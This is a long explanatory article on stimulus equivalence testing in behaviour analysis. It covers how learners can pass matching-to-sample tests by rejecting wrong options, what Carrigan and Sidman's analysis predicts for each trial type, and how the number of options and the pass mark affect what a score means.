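# Passing equivalence tests by elimination: how learners do it and how to design tests that detect it

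## What an equivalence test measures and how elimination can pass it

Stimulus equivalence is a term from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that explains behaviour by its circumstances and consequences. A learner shows it by treating all the items in a group as interchangeable after learning only some of the pairings. Suppose a child learns to point to a picture of a car on hearing "car", and then to point to the printed word on hearing "car". If the child can match the printed word to the picture with no further teaching, the spoken word, the picture and the printed word form an equivalence class. An equivalence test uses a series of trials to check for such untaught matches. Almost all of these tests present a choice between options, so a learner can also score well by ruling options out.

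The American psychologist Murray Sidman began this line of research in 1971 with a study of reading. *Outlining a dialogue between Sidman and Hayes about emergent relations (1982-1994)* (Spector Azoubel and Micheletto, 2021) describes a young man with an intellectual disability who could already name 20 pictures and pick the right picture when he heard its name. Sidman taught him to pick the right printed word when he heard it. He then matched printed words to pictures and pictures to printed words, and he could read the words aloud. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* (2025) counts 40 new relations between pictures and print, produced by 40 relations that began with a spoken word.

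Psychologists had studied indirect links since the 1930s, mostly by other methods. Eilifsen and Arntzen (2021), in *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence*, describe an experiment in which 20 college students learned to answer nonsense syllables from list A with syllables from list B, and B syllables with syllables from list C. The researchers then looked at how well the students learned to answer A with C. Unlike Sidman's procedure, which displayed the options, this experiment required students to say each syllable aloud with no options in front of them, so they had little to eliminate.

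### Matching-to-sample

In matching-to-sample, the learner sees one item, the sample, and picks one of several others, the comparisons. During training, the learner gets feedback after each choice, such as a sound, a coin or a food pellet. Researchers label each item with a letter for its set and a number for its class. For example, *Derived generalization of attentional bias for laboratory-induced threat* (2022) used two classes, A1-B1-C1 and A2-B2-C2, with coloured rectangles as the A items, nonsense syllables as the B items and coloured shapes as the C items. A1 might be a green rectangle, B1 the syllable VEK and C1 a blue circle, which belong together only because the experimenter grouped them.

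Training in the example covers AB and BC. When B1 and B2 are the comparisons, B1 is correct if the sample is A1, and B2 is correct if the sample is A2. The BC trials work the same way, with B1 or B2 as the sample and C1 and C2 as the comparisons. The correct comparison on a trial is the S+, and a wrong one is an S-. An item's label depends on the trial, so B2 is the S- after A1 and the S+ after A2. Plazas and Peña (2015), in *Effects of Procedural Variations in the Training of Negative Relations*, treat this double role as a defining feature of the standard procedure. They point out that, as a side effect, training with three classes and three comparisons presents twice as many wrong pairs as right ones.

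A node is an item that links two others in training. Here the nodes are B1 and B2, and B1 is the only link between A1 and C1. The training structure, meaning the layout of the taught pairs, determines which items are nodes. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three structures for a class of four: a linear series (AB, BC, CD), one-to-many (AB, AC, AD) and many-to-one (BA, CA, DA). All three need one pair fewer than the class has members. In the linear series, two nodes, B and C, lie between A and D. In the other two structures, A is the only node and every other item is paired directly with it.

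### Why the test has three parts

The definition that researchers still use dates from 1982. Sidman and Tailby (2006), in *Discriminação condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo*, the Portuguese translation of the paper they published that year, start from a gap in what training can show. A learner who always picks B1 after A1 has shown a conditional relation, "if A1, then B1". Whether A1 and B1 have also become equivalent is a further matter, and a perfect record on the taught trials gives no clue to it. For a criterion they turned to elementary mathematics, where a relation R is an equivalence relation if it has three properties:

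- Reflexivity: aRa. Every item bears the relation to itself.
- Symmetry: if aRb, then bRa.
- Transitivity: if aRb and bRc, then aRc.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive divides a set into groups that don't overlap, as the word "class" presupposes. Two of these properties are not enough to sort people into groups whose members can stand in for one another. For example, "at least as tall as" is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, and "lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

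Each property translates into a kind of trial. In the example, the tests for the first class look like this:

| Trial | Sample | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught (AB) | A1 | B1 | B2 |
| Taught (BC) | B1 | C1 | C2 |
| Reflexivity | A1 | A1 | A2 |
| Symmetry | B1 | A1 | A2 |
| Transitivity | A1 | C1 | C2 |
| Symmetry and transitivity combined | C1 | A1 | A2 |

Across both classes, four taught relations should yield fourteen untaught ones: six reflexive, four symmetric, two transitive and two combined. Some papers, including *Exploratory Study of Equivalence under Conjoint Select and Reject Control* (Plazas, 2024), call the combined trial the equivalence test.

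Whether a trial can test transitivity alone depends on the training structure. After AB and BC training, a learner can go from A1 to C1 without reversing a trained relation. After AB and AC training, a learner must reverse A1-B1 to go from B1 to C1, so the trial tests symmetry and transitivity together. Trials that follow many-to-one training also test both. A learner who fails such a trial may lack either property, so the designer needs a separate symmetry test to tell which.

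Reflexivity is easy to test incorrectly. Sidman and Tailby warn against teaching it directly, because a learner rewarded for matching red to red and green to green might be matching red to "bright" and green to "dark". They therefore accept only identity matching that extends to new items without feedback. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) explains that animals can pass an identity task in an even cruder way, by learning which side to peck for each display, since two shapes and two side positions allow only four displays. Eilifsen and Arntzen note that researchers seldom test reflexivity in studies with people.

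No test trial can include feedback, because rewarding the learner for picking A1 after B1 would teach the relation that the trial is supposed to detect. Researchers usually mix these test trials with trials already taught, some of which are still rewarded, so that the learner keeps responding.

In Sidman and Tailby's own experiment, eight children aged five to seven learned to match Greek letters. Set A consisted of spoken letter names, and sets B, C and D of printed letters, with three items in each set and up to three options on a trial. The children learned AB, AC and DC, nine relations in all, and had to get 44 of 45 mixed trials right. The experimenters then cut the rate of reward in steps to one correct trial in five, so that an unrewarded probe no longer stood out. The full set of tests covered 18 untaught relations, twice as many as the children had been taught. Six of the eight children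 immediately matched B letters to D letters in both directions, although training had linked the two sets only through A and C. The experimenters could test simple symmetry only between C and D, because children cannot listen to three spoken options at the same time.

The children also named the letters aloud. A shared name was neither necessary nor sufficient for a class to form, and Sidman took this as evidence that equivalence does not depend on naming. Others disagreed. Spector Azoubel and Micheletto describe a 1986 experiment by Devany and colleagues with twelve children, four of whom had no functional speech. Only the eight who could speak showed equivalence. The groups were too small to settle the matter, but the result made success or failure on these tests important evidence in the argument about language.

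### One correct choice, two explanations

In a single AB trial, the sample is A1 and the options are B1 and B2. A learner who picks B1 may have learned that B1 goes with A1, or may have learned only that B2 is wrong after A1 and picked the other option.

A longer record does not help distinguish these explanations. As Plazas points out, a two-option trial gives a learner equal opportunity to learn the right pair and the wrong pair, and the learner can reach any training criterion by learning either pair, both, or a mixture (the right pair for A1, the wrong pair for A2). The explanations can be told apart only by changing the trial, for instance by replacing B1 or B2 with an unfamiliar item.

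Behaviour analysts call the two possibilities select control and reject control. *This or not that* (Wolff, Galizio and Bruce, 2024) defines select control as choice governed by the relation between the sample and the correct comparison. Under reject control, the relation between the sample and the wrong comparison governs the choice, and the correct comparison plays no part until the learner responds to it.

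Exclusion is a wider term that means choosing an option because the learner knows the others are wrong or belong elsewhere. A learner may avoid B2 after A1 because that pair earned an error, or because the learner reasons that B2 is already the partner of A2 and so cannot be the partner of A1. The second reason requires no memory of A1 and B2 together. Exclusion is common in language. *Learning by exclusion in individuals with autism and Down syndrome* (2017) credits the phrase "responding by exclusion" to Dixon, who wrote in 1977 that people given an unfamiliar sample pick the unfamiliar comparison over one that they have already matched to something else. They may or may not remember the new pairing afterwards.

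### Deriving new rejections, or only remembering old ones

Discussions of elimination often run together two learners who have little in common apart from their attention to the wrong option.

One way of passing by elimination involves deriving new relations. In 1992 Carrigan and Sidman proposed, in an analysis that Plazas sets out in detail, that rejecting can itself be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Suppose a learner in the example has learned "after A1, avoid B2" and derives the reverse, "after B2, avoid A1". On the symmetry trial with B2 as the sample and A1 and A2 as the options, the learner avoids A1 and so chooses A2, which is correct. A learner under select control does the same kind of derivation when it works out "after B2, pick A2" from "after A2, pick B2". But the two kinds of control lead to different choices when a trial links A to C through the single node B. There, derived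 rejections lead to the option scored as wrong, so a learner who has derived a good deal can still get a low score.

The evidence that people do this is suggestive but fairly limited. Plazas cites a 1993 study by Johnson and Sidman in which three participants behaved as the analysis predicts, and a later study by Perez and colleagues that also supports it. In his own second experiment, training meant to produce only reject control did not lead to the predicted pattern. Researchers still use the idea to explain reversed scores, as *Comparing delayed matching to sample with three variations of the training‐IRAP* (2026) does for several of its adult participants.

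The other learner remembers only which comparisons were wrong with which samples, and has derived nothing from this. Carrillo and colleagues wrote a program that is very similar, though it also stores the right pairs. Every ordered pair of sample and comparison starts with a value near 0.5. Training raises the value to 1 if the pair earns a reward and lowers it to 0 if it does not. On a test trial, the program chooses the option with the highest value, and tiny random differences in the starting values break ties.

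After ordinary AB and BC training, the program's entries for A1 are 1 for B1, 0 for B2 and about 0.5 for everything else. On the transitivity trial, with C1 and C2 as the options, it can only guess. But if C2 replaces B2 as the wrong option on some of the A1 training trials, the entry for A1 and C2 drops to 0. The entry for A1 and C1 stays near 0.5, so the program picks C1 every time. It passes the transitivity trial without using B1, the node that links A1 to C1. In one of the training conditions that Carrillo and colleagues simulated, the program scored between 86 and 95 per cent on all three properties.

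This strategy could not have worked on Sidman and Tailby's main test. During training the children never saw a D letter as the sample with B letters as the options, or the reverse, so they had not learned whether any such pair was right or wrong. A child who relied only on remembered pairs would have had to guess among three letters.

Not all learning about wrong options is a contaminant. Plazas and Peña found that university students who knew the right pairs well, but had weak knowledge of which items from the other classes to reject, seldom formed classes, while students who were strong on both usually did. Knowing what A1 does not go with may be part of how a person learns to see two classes as distinct. A score is suspect when the learner could have achieved it using only the stored pairs.

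This difference limits what anyone can conclude from a pass. A teacher whose pupil picks the right printed word from two cannot yet assume that the pupil would know it among unfamiliar words. In animal cognition, Sidman's group found symmetry in children but not in rhesus monkeys or baboons in 1982. An animal that passes by remembering which pairs are wrong gives no reason to revise that contrast, but one that derives new rejections might, even if it scores poorly. When a neural network does no better than a table of stored pairs, as Carrillo and colleagues found in several conditions, its score is not evidence that it has formed a class.

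## Working out what each strategy predicts before testing

On a test with two options, a learner who has picked up nothing should score about 50 per cent. A learner who scores near zero must be following a rule, because nobody is wrong that reliably by chance. Designers can prepare for such results by working out before testing what a learner using each strategy would choose on every kind of trial, and then including the trials on which the choices differ. Carrigan and Sidman worked out these predictions for select and reject control in a 1992 theoretical paper. Perez and Tomanari (2008), in *Controles por seleção e rejeição em treinos de discriminação condicional*, go through Carrigan and Sidman's analysis case by case.

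### Carrigan and Sidman's analysis

Carrigan and Sidman split a conditional relation into the pair of items that controls the choice (A1 and B1 under select control, A1 and B2 under reject control) and what the learner does on seeing that pair. They proposed that the controlling pairs combine into equivalence classes under both types of control.

Suppose a learner goes through AB and BC training under reject control on every trial. The learner comes out with four rules:

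- After A1, avoid B2.
- After A2, avoid B1.
- After B1, avoid C2.
- After B2, avoid C1.

Each rule joins two items that the experimenter meant to keep apart. A1 joins B2 and B2 joins C1, so the learner forms the classes A1-B2-C1 and A2-B1-C2 instead of the planned A1-B1-C1 and A2-B2-C2. When a test presents a sample and a comparison from one of the learner's classes, the learner avoids the comparison, as in training.

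On a reflexivity trial with A1 as the sample and A1 and A2 as the options, the learner avoids A1 and picks A2, the odd item. On a symmetry trial, the learner only has to reverse a taught rule, and its choices look normal. On the transitivity trial, "after A1, avoid B2" and "after B2, avoid C1" combine into "after A1, avoid C1", so the learner picks C2, which counts as an error.

The transitivity step is the most debatable, because "does not go with" is not a transitive relation in ordinary reasoning. If Ann is not on Bob's team, Bob is not on Carol's, and there are only two teams, then Ann and Carol are teammates. A person who reasoned this way from the same four rules would put A1 with C1, pick C1 and pass. Carrigan and Sidman's learner also links A1 to C1, through B2, but avoids C1 when shown A1, because avoidance is the only response that training attached to linked pairs. Logic does not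 require either response, so the prediction that learning by rejection reverses scores is a hypothesis about behaviour.

### Counting the taught links

Carrigan and Sidman predicted that in transitivity tests, the learner reverses the expected answer when an odd number of nodes separates the two items. The same rule also covers reflexivity and symmetry if we count taught links instead of nodes. Two items paired directly in training are one link apart, two items with one node between them are two links apart, and an item is zero links from itself.

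Under reject control, every link crosses from one planned class to the other. The item the learner avoids is therefore in the other class after one or three links, and in the sample's own class after two. The learner gives the expected answer only when the avoided item is in the other class, which happens only when the number of links is odd.

In symbols, let +1 stand for the first planned class, −1 for the second, and k for the number of links. If the sample belongs to class x, the avoided comparison belongs to class x(−1)^k and the chosen comparison belongs to class x(−1)^(k+1). The chosen comparison is therefore in the sample's class exactly when k is odd.

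With a four-item chain, training covers AB, BC and CD. The learner's classes under reject control are A1-B2-C1-D2 and A2-B1-C2-D1, and there are thirteen untaught trial types to work through:

- Reflexivity (AA, BB, CC, DD), no links: the learner avoids the sample's double and picks A2 after A1, B2 after B1, C2 after C1 and D2 after D1. All four are wrong.
- Symmetry (BA, CB, DC), one link: after B1 the learner avoids A2 and picks A1, after C1 avoids B2 and picks B1, and after D1 avoids C2 and picks C1. All three are correct.
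- One node (AC, BD, CA, DB), two links: after A1 the learner avoids C1 and picks C2, and after B1 avoids D1 and picks D2. In the opposite direction, the learner picks A2 after C1 and B2 after D1. All four are wrong.
- Two nodes (AD, DA), three links: after A1 the learner avoids D2 and picks D1, and after D1 avoids A2 and picks A1. Both are correct.

If the designer adds a fifth set, E, the strategy also predicts errors on CE and EC, which are two links apart, and on AE and EA, which are four links apart. It predicts correct responses on BE and EB, which are three links apart.

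The training structure determines how much of this pattern a test can reveal. After one-to-many or many-to-one training, any two items not paired in training are two links apart, so a learner who derives rejections gets every transitivity trial wrong. Only a linear series of four or more sets includes transitivity trials that this learner gets right. Low scores at two links and high scores at three are hard to explain in any other way, since the longer connection should, if anything, be harder.

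### Which trials separate which strategies

Two other strategies belong in the comparison. A learner who relies on remembered wrong pairs knows the taught rules only in the direction in which they were learned, and has no record to consult when B1 is the sample and the options are A1 and A2. A guesser has no record at all. For samples from the first class, the predictions are:

| Trial type | Sample and options | Links | Select control | Reject control with derivation | Remembered wrong pairs | Guessing |
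|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught (AB, BC, CD) | A1: B1 or B2 | 1 | B1 | B1 | B1 | either |
| Reflexivity (AA, BB, CC, DD) | A1: A1 or A2 | 0 | A1 | A2 | either | either |
| Symmetry (BA, CB, DC) | B1: A1 or A2 | 1 | A1 | A1 | either | either |
| Transitivity, one node (AC, BD) | A1: C1 or C2 | 2 | C1 | C2 | either | either |
| Combined, one node (CA, DB) | C1: A1 or A2 | 2 | A1 | A2 | either | either |
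| Transitivity, two nodes (AD) | A1: D1 or D2 | 3 | D1 | D1 | either | either |
| Combined, two nodes (DA) | D1: A1 or A2 | 3 | A1 | A1 | either | either |

The select column assumes that the learner also derives the untaught relations. It also applies to a person who infers from the rejections that there are two teams. The predictions in the column for remembered wrong pairs hold only if training never showed the tested sample with the tested wrong option. If C2 has already been a wrong option after A1, the learner can answer the AC trial correctly from memory alone.

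Only reflexivity and one-node trials separate select control, which predicts a score of 100 per cent on them, from derived rejection, which predicts zero. Remembering wrong pairs should yield about 50 per cent on any type of untaught trial, which distinguishes it from both of these strategies. It differs from guessing only on the taught trials, where a guesser could not have met the training criterion.

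Symmetry trials alone therefore can't show whether a learner is selecting or rejecting, because both strategies pass. A pass does rule out guessing and one-way memory, but a learner could still pass from memory by storing each wrong pair without regard to which item was the sample. For example, remembering that A2 and B1 don't go together is enough to answer a trial with B1 as the sample and A1 and A2 as the options. Two-node trials are harder to pass from memory, because training never showed A and D items together, but they don't distinguish selecting from rejecting either.

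Pooling the trial types can hide which strategy a learner used. In a three-item chain with equal numbers of BA, CB, AC and CA trials, a learner who derives rejections gets the first two types right and the last two wrong, and so scores 50 per cent. In the four-item chain without reflexivity trials, the same learner gets five types out of nine right, or 56 per cent. Either score looks like guessing. Averaging over people can also hide their strategies, since a group with equal numbers of selectors and rejecters would average 50 per cent on one-node trials even though no member scored close to that. The designer therefore needs each person's score on each trial type.

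### Adults trained to reject

Johnson and Sidman published the first journal test of these predictions in 1993. They trained three adults in AB and BC, tested them, then added CD and tested them again. Two features of the training encouraged participants to choose by rejecting the wrong comparison. First, after A1, the wrong comparison was always B2, while the correct one was sometimes B1 and sometimes X1, X2 or X3, which belonged to no class. Participants could learn a single rule about what to avoid instead of four rules about what to pick. Second, a white square replaced the correct comparison after the options appeared, and participants could choose the square instead. The delay before the replacement was 0.1 seconds at first and increased as training went on.

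Perez and Tomanari report that the participants generally scored near zero on the one-node trials and high on symmetry and the two-node trials, as the link count predicts. Only one of the three took reflexivity tests, and that person also scored near zero. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to have produced this alternation of high and low scores in all three people. The experiment shows that reject control can reverse the scores, but not how often people learn this way in ordinary training, where the correct option stays on the screen.

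In two theses that repeated the test, each participant learned some items under reject control and others under select control. Magnusson (2002) kept both of Johnson and Sidman's devices and tested two participants. After the reject training, one scored at or near zero on reflexivity, transitivity and the combined trials. The other was at chance on transitivity, and failed reflexivity only when Magnusson repeated the tests. Both scored high on every test after the select training.

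Perez's 2008 master's thesis dropped the disappearing option and relied on the imbalance alone. It also began with ordinary training, after which all four university students passed every test. In the reject phase, only one student showed the reversed pattern, with at most one correct answer in any session of transitivity, combined or reflexivity trials, and high scores on symmetry. A second student took twice as many training sessions as the first and then passed. Perez and Tomanari suggest that she had learned to select each of the four correct options, which takes longer. The other two seemed to have carried over a general way of responding from the earlier training.

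A larger study had a similar outcome. Huziwara, Cedro and colleagues (2014), in *Considerações experimentais sobre os efeitos do controle por rejeição*, trained 23 university students on a four-item chain, with four correct comparisons to each wrong one. Black squares covered the options, and the students could uncover each option once per trial, for 0.3 seconds. The six tests had 16 trials each. The researchers required at least 14 correct answers where the reject analysis predicts success and at most 2 where it predicts failure. A guesser would score 2 or lower about once in 480 attempts.

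One of the 23 students met the requirement on five of the six tests, and nobody else met it on more than three. On the BD trials, which have one node, four students scored between zero and 12.5 per cent, three scored above 80 per cent and the other sixteen scored between 30 and 60 per cent. Huziwara and colleagues note that in most earlier attempts to induce reject control, participants also failed the tests with scores around 50 per cent instead of reversing them.

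Johnson and Sidman's study probably differed from the later ones in controlling what the participants looked at. Perez (2012), in *Equivalência de estímulos e transferência de função*, had adults uncover the options before choosing, and found reject control only in those who had to look at the wrong comparison on every training trial. Preventing them from seeing the correct comparison made reject control more likely. Huziwara and colleagues describe the design, in which fifteen participants were in three groups, with the correct comparison hidden on 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the training trials. The reversed pattern was most common in the 75 per cent group.

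The reversed pattern in the table's reject column is strong evidence of reject control, but its absence is only weak evidence against it because, in these results, most people whose training favoured rejection did not show the pattern. A middling score could mean either that a person learned to reject but derived nothing, or that they never learned to reject.

### Both kinds of control in the same person

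The best test of the analysis so far combines hidden options with an imbalance in their numbers. Perez, Tomanari and Vaidya (2015), in *Effects of select and reject control on equivalence class formation*, taught adults AB and BC relations under reject control and DE and EF relations under select control. Because each participant learned both sets, differences in ability or attitude to the task could not explain a gap between the sets. Participants were generally highly accurate on every test with the D, E and F items, but they scored high only on symmetry with the A, B and C items.

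A second experiment extended the reject training to a fourth set. Participants now scored high only on symmetry and the two-node trials. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the simpler explanation that reject training merely produced weaker learning. Weaker learning should have lowered scores on the two-node trials at least as much as on the one-node trials.

A choice test gives only indirect evidence about classes. According to the analysis, A1 and C1 belong to one class for a learner under reject control, but the evidence for this is that the learner picks C2. Perez and colleagues therefore added a test of transfer of function, which gives one item a new function and checks which other items acquire it without teaching. Participants learned one keyboard response to A1 and another to A2. According to Huziwara and colleagues, the response to A1 transferred to B2, C1 and D2, and the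 response to A2 transferred to B1, C2 and D1. These are the classes that Carrigan and Sidman predicted, and the transfer test did not require participants to choose between comparisons.

The link count also helps in designing this test, but the pattern is reversed. The planned class is A1-B1-C1-D1 and the class under reject control is A1-B2-C1-D2, so C1 should take on A1's role under either kind of control. Only B and D items, which are an odd number of links from A, can distinguish the two kinds of control. Testing transfer from A to C alone would give the same result for a selector and a rejecter, even though AC is one of the choice trials that separate them best.

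Huziwara and colleagues suggest a third measure, the N400, but did not try it themselves. The N400 is a brain wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit the word before it. If A1 and C1 share a class under reject control, a person who reliably picks C2 on the choice test should still show no N400 when C1 follows A1. The same person should show one when D1 follows A1, despite picking D1 on the test.

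### When a learner selects some pairs and rejects others

All these predictions assume that one kind of control prevails throughout training. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and a learner may select on AB trials and reject on BC trials. This learner knows "after A1, pick B1" and "after B1, avoid C2". The two rules link A1 to C2 but don't determine whether the learner, given A1, will pick C2, which is wrong, or avoid it, which is right. Carrigan and Sidman concluded that the results of such trials can't be predicted from the training alone.

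Perez, Tomanari and Vaidya (2017), in *Effects of heterogeneous controlling relations on tests of transitivity and equivalence*, tested this with five participants who had learned AB, BC and CD under reject control and DE and EF under select control. They reviewed those relations and then tested pairs connected through both kinds. Participants scored high on CE and EC trials, which had one reject link and one select link. Scores varied on BE and EB trials, which had two reject links and one select link, and on AF and FA trials, which had three reject links and two select links.

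Two simple rules could account for the high scores on CE. One is that a single rejected link along the way makes the learner avoid the item at the end. After C1 that item is E2, so the learner picks E1. The same rule predicts errors on BE and correct answers on AF. The other rule is to reason in terms of two teams, which predicts correct answers on every test. Neither rule describes the whole group, because scores on the longer tests varied. Those tests had both more links and more rejected links than CE, so the results can't show whether the length of the connection or the mixture of links caused the difficulty.

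Perez and colleagues suggest that mixed control may explain many of the common failures in equivalence studies. If so, a score of about 50 per cent on one-node trials has at least three possible sources: guessing, remembering the taught pairs without deriving anything, and learning a full set of relations that lead to conflicting choices. Tests of untaught relations cannot distinguish between these. A designer who needs to know the source has to examine the taught pairs one at a time, for example with the blank-comparison probes that Wolff and colleagues used with rats.

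A learner may also select and reject on the same trial, having learned both that B1 goes with A1 and that B2 does not. Carrigan and Sidman's analysis seems to make this an obstacle, since the two kinds of control lead to incompatible classes. Yet, as Plazas notes, ordinary training can teach both kinds, and equivalence very often follows it. Perez and Tomanari describe two studies in which having both even appeared to help:

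- Arantes (2008) covered one of the options with a mask during training. Classes did not form when the mask was on the wrong option in most trials, nor when it was on the correct option in most trials. They formed only when it covered each of them half the time.
- Carr and colleagues (2000) worked with people who had very little language. Five of them passed the equivalence tests, and four of these five also showed signs of both selecting and rejecting when unfamiliar items replaced one of the options.

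Perez and Tomanari consider these results inconclusive because they lack additional controls and may not generalise. However, the results do count against assuming that good learners have pure select control, and against treating every sign of rejection as a defect. Johnson and Sidman's participants reversed their scores after training that made the correct option hard to look at, which makes them very different from a learner who knows both which option to select and which to reject on each trial.

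### Habits that people bring to reflexivity trials

Selectors and rejecters should give opposite answers on reflexivity trials, which are also easy to build and need no node. But people have been matching identical things for years before they come to the laboratory, and have met plenty of puzzles that ask for the odd one out. When a participant matches A1 to A1, the choice may have nothing to do with AB and BC training. Carrigan and Sidman allowed for this possibility.

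Huziwara and colleagues' data suggest that the habit is strong. After training that favoured rejection, more than half of their 23 students scored above 80 per cent on each of the two reflexivity tests, but most of the group scored only between 30 and 60 per cent on the BD trials. Many evidently matched identical items without having formed the planned classes. Some of the students whom Plazas trained only to select made the opposite error and still picked the odd item.

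Huziwara and colleagues regard reflexivity as the steadiest sign of reject control. About a third of their students picked the odd item on the CC trials, and most of these did so again on the DD trials. By contrast, success on one symmetry test did not guarantee success on the other. Most researchers stopped testing reflexivity because a pass on transitivity seemed to imply it, but Huziwara and colleagues agree with Perez that they should start again. However, a habit would also produce consistency across CC and DD, because a student who has decided that the task is to find the odd one out will do so with any set of items.

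In the 2015 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the same adults were accurate on reflexivity with items they had learned by selecting and inaccurate with items they had learned by rejecting. A fixed habit cannot produce both results in one person, so training must have caused at least some of the difference. Habit can still determine how people respond when training has not firmly established either selecting or rejecting, which may be usual after milder procedures.

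A designer can check what habit a participant already has by giving a few unrewarded identity trials before training, with items that appear nowhere else in the experiment. If the participant matches identical items there but later picks the odd one among the A, B and C items, training is the more likely cause. If the participant picks the odd item from the start, the designer can't use the reflexivity score to tell select from reject control and has to rely on the one-node trials.

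## Deciding how many options to offer and what score to require

A learner who knows that one option is wrong can find the right one by elimination on a two-option trial, but must still choose between two options on a three-option trial. Sidman concluded in "Two choices are not enough" (1987) that tests should offer more than two options, and Carrigan and Sidman repeated this in 1992. Experiments since then have not shown that extra options help more people form equivalence classes, but the number of options still affects what a high score means.

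### The argument for three options

Carrigan and Sidman argued for more than two options by counting the rules a learner needs. With two options, selecting and rejecting each take one rule per sample. With three, selecting still takes one but rejecting takes two, because a learner who avoids only B2 after A1 may pick B3. In general, a taught relation with n classes has n right pairs and n(n − 1) wrong ones, so four classes give 4 right pairs and 12 wrong ones. Carrigan and Sidman assumed that people tend to learn whichever takes fewer rules. They recommended three options as a compromise, since larger displays are inconvenient.

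Boelens (2002), in *Studying Stimulus Equivalence*, defends the two-option format. He points out that nobody had shown rejection to be unimportant with three options, and that several studies suggested otherwise. In these studies, people first learned an ordinary three-option task, and the experimenters then replaced one of the comparisons with a blank or "none" option, which was correct only if it replaced the right comparison. College students, children aged three to five, and children and adolescents with severe intellectual disabilities all kept choosing correctly. They could pick the blank at the right times only if they recognised the other options as wrong. Boelens concedes that the experimenters taught this skill, so the studies don't prove that people reject in ordinary three-option training.

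In Plazas and Peña's study, the students who learned both the right and the wrong pairs had trained with three options, so a third option evidently doesn't stop people from learning about the wrong options.

Boelens also objects to how Carrigan and Sidman redefined conditional relations. Sidman and Tailby defined them by observable choices, and their predictions for untaught trials don't depend on the number of options. Carrigan and Sidman defined them by what controls the choice, which an observer can't see. Boelens finds their use of this definition circular, because they infer rejection from reversed scores and then use rejection to explain those scores. He would rather treat Johnson and Sidman's reversals as showing the limits of equivalence. Sidman and Tailby's definition suits a researcher who wants to know when classes form, but it doesn't distinguish a learner who selects from one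 who eliminates. Still, the complaint about circularity is fair, and answering it requires trials that change the options.

A third option also makes rejection harder to detect from test scores, a drawback that the argument about effort leaves out. With two options, derived rejection produces near-zero scores on one-node trials, which are easy to recognise. With three options, a rejecter learns to avoid B2 and B3 after A1, C1 and C3 after B2, and C1 and C2 after B3. When linked, these rules lead the learner to avoid C1, C2 and C3 alike after A1, so the analysis predicts no particular choice. A designer who wants to detect rejection from the test scores alone is better off with two options.

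### Pass rates with two, three, four and six options

Saunders, Chaney and Marquis (2005), in *Equivalence Class Establishment With Two-, Three-, and Four-Choice Matching to Sample*, tested the recommendation with 12 people aged 56 to 89. Each person worked through 18 sets of line drawings, six for each of the three training structures. A third of the sets had two classes and two options, a third had three of each, and a third had four. To pass, a person had to get at least 83 per cent of the untaught trials right, with no more than one error on any relation. Anyone who failed but then passed a symmetry test could try once more.

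| Options | Sets passed, of 72 | Sets with three-item classes passed, of 36 | Median training trials per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 25 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 27 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 38 | 20 | 42 |

The number of passes did not differ statistically significantly, and extra options made training longer. The two-option sets also produced few signs of rejection. After linear-series training, only one person scored low on one-node trials and perfectly on two-node trials. In a second experiment, with six people, the sample disappeared when the options came up. Extra options again did not help, and two more people showed signs of rejection.

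Saunders and colleagues suggest that extra options may have discouraged rejection, but that this effect may have been cancelled out because each option came with an extra class, giving people more items to tell apart. Boldrin, Vilela and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the use of two choices in the matching-to-sample procedure*, avoided this problem by using the same six comparisons in both formats. One format showed all six on every trial. The other showed the correct one with one of the other five, which changed from trial to trial, so a learner who relied on rejecting wrong options would have needed five rules per sample. Classes formed in all conditions, even when people trained with two options and took the test with six, or the reverse.

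These results make it hard to defend using three options to get more people to pass. They don't show that a pass with two options means the same as a pass with four, because a pass rate counts everyone who reached the required score, however they chose their answers.

### How far partial elimination raises a score

Suppose a trial has n options and the learner can rule out e of the wrong ones. If the learner guesses evenly among the rest, the chance of a correct choice is 1/(n − e). A learner who can rule out two of four options has a 1/2 chance of being correct, the same as someone guessing on a two-option trial. A learner who can rule out every wrong option is always correct, however many options the trial has.

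Most learners will know more about some trials than others. If a learner knows each wrong pair with probability q, independently of the rest, the expected score is the average of 1/(n − e) over the possible values of e. For q below 1, this works out as (1 − qⁿ)/(n(1 − q)):

| Wrong pairs known | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Half | 75% | 58% | 47% |
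| Nine in ten | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Extra options mainly lower the scores of learners with patchy knowledge. With four options, a learner who recognises nine in ten wrong pairs as wrong can still expect to score above Saunders and colleagues' 83 per cent mark. To stop such a learner from passing by elimination, the designer has to choose wrong options that training has not already marked as wrong.

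### What a pass mark rules out

A pass mark protects against guessing. On a test of 16 two-option trials with a pass mark of 14, a guesser has about a 1 in 480 chance of passing. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses, and 137 of them pass: 120 with exactly 14 right, 16 with 15 right and one with all 16 right. With three options per trial and the same pass mark, the chance falls to about 1 in 84,000.

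A learner who can eliminate every wrong option always passes. Raising the pass mark to 16 out of 16 cuts a guesser's chance of passing to 1 in 65,536 but doesn't affect this learner. Partial elimination also removes the benefit of a third option, because a learner who can always rule out one of the three is back to a 0.2 per cent chance of passing.

The figure of 0.2 per cent is for one person taking one test. If 50 guessers each took four such tests, the chance of at least one pass among the 200 results would be about 34 per cent. A study that tests many relations, or allows second attempts, therefore needs a stricter pass mark or must require each person to pass on several relations.

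### Consistent pairing that nobody taught

These calculations assume that a person who does not know the answers guesses afresh on each trial. People used to matching tasks may instead choose their own pairing and stick to it. Behaviour analysts call this unreinforced conditional selection, or generalised conditional responding.

In *An analysis of generalized contextual control of conditional discriminations*, Serna and Pérez-González (2003) used the habit to produce pairs without teaching them. Two college students first learned to match A items to B items, and to swap the pairs when a particular cue appeared. They then saw new C and D items, without feedback. Both students came to choose one D item after C1 and the other after C2 on more than 90 per cent of the trials in a block of 32. When the cue for swapping appeared with these items, the students swapped the pairs they had made up,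 just as they had swapped the taught ones.

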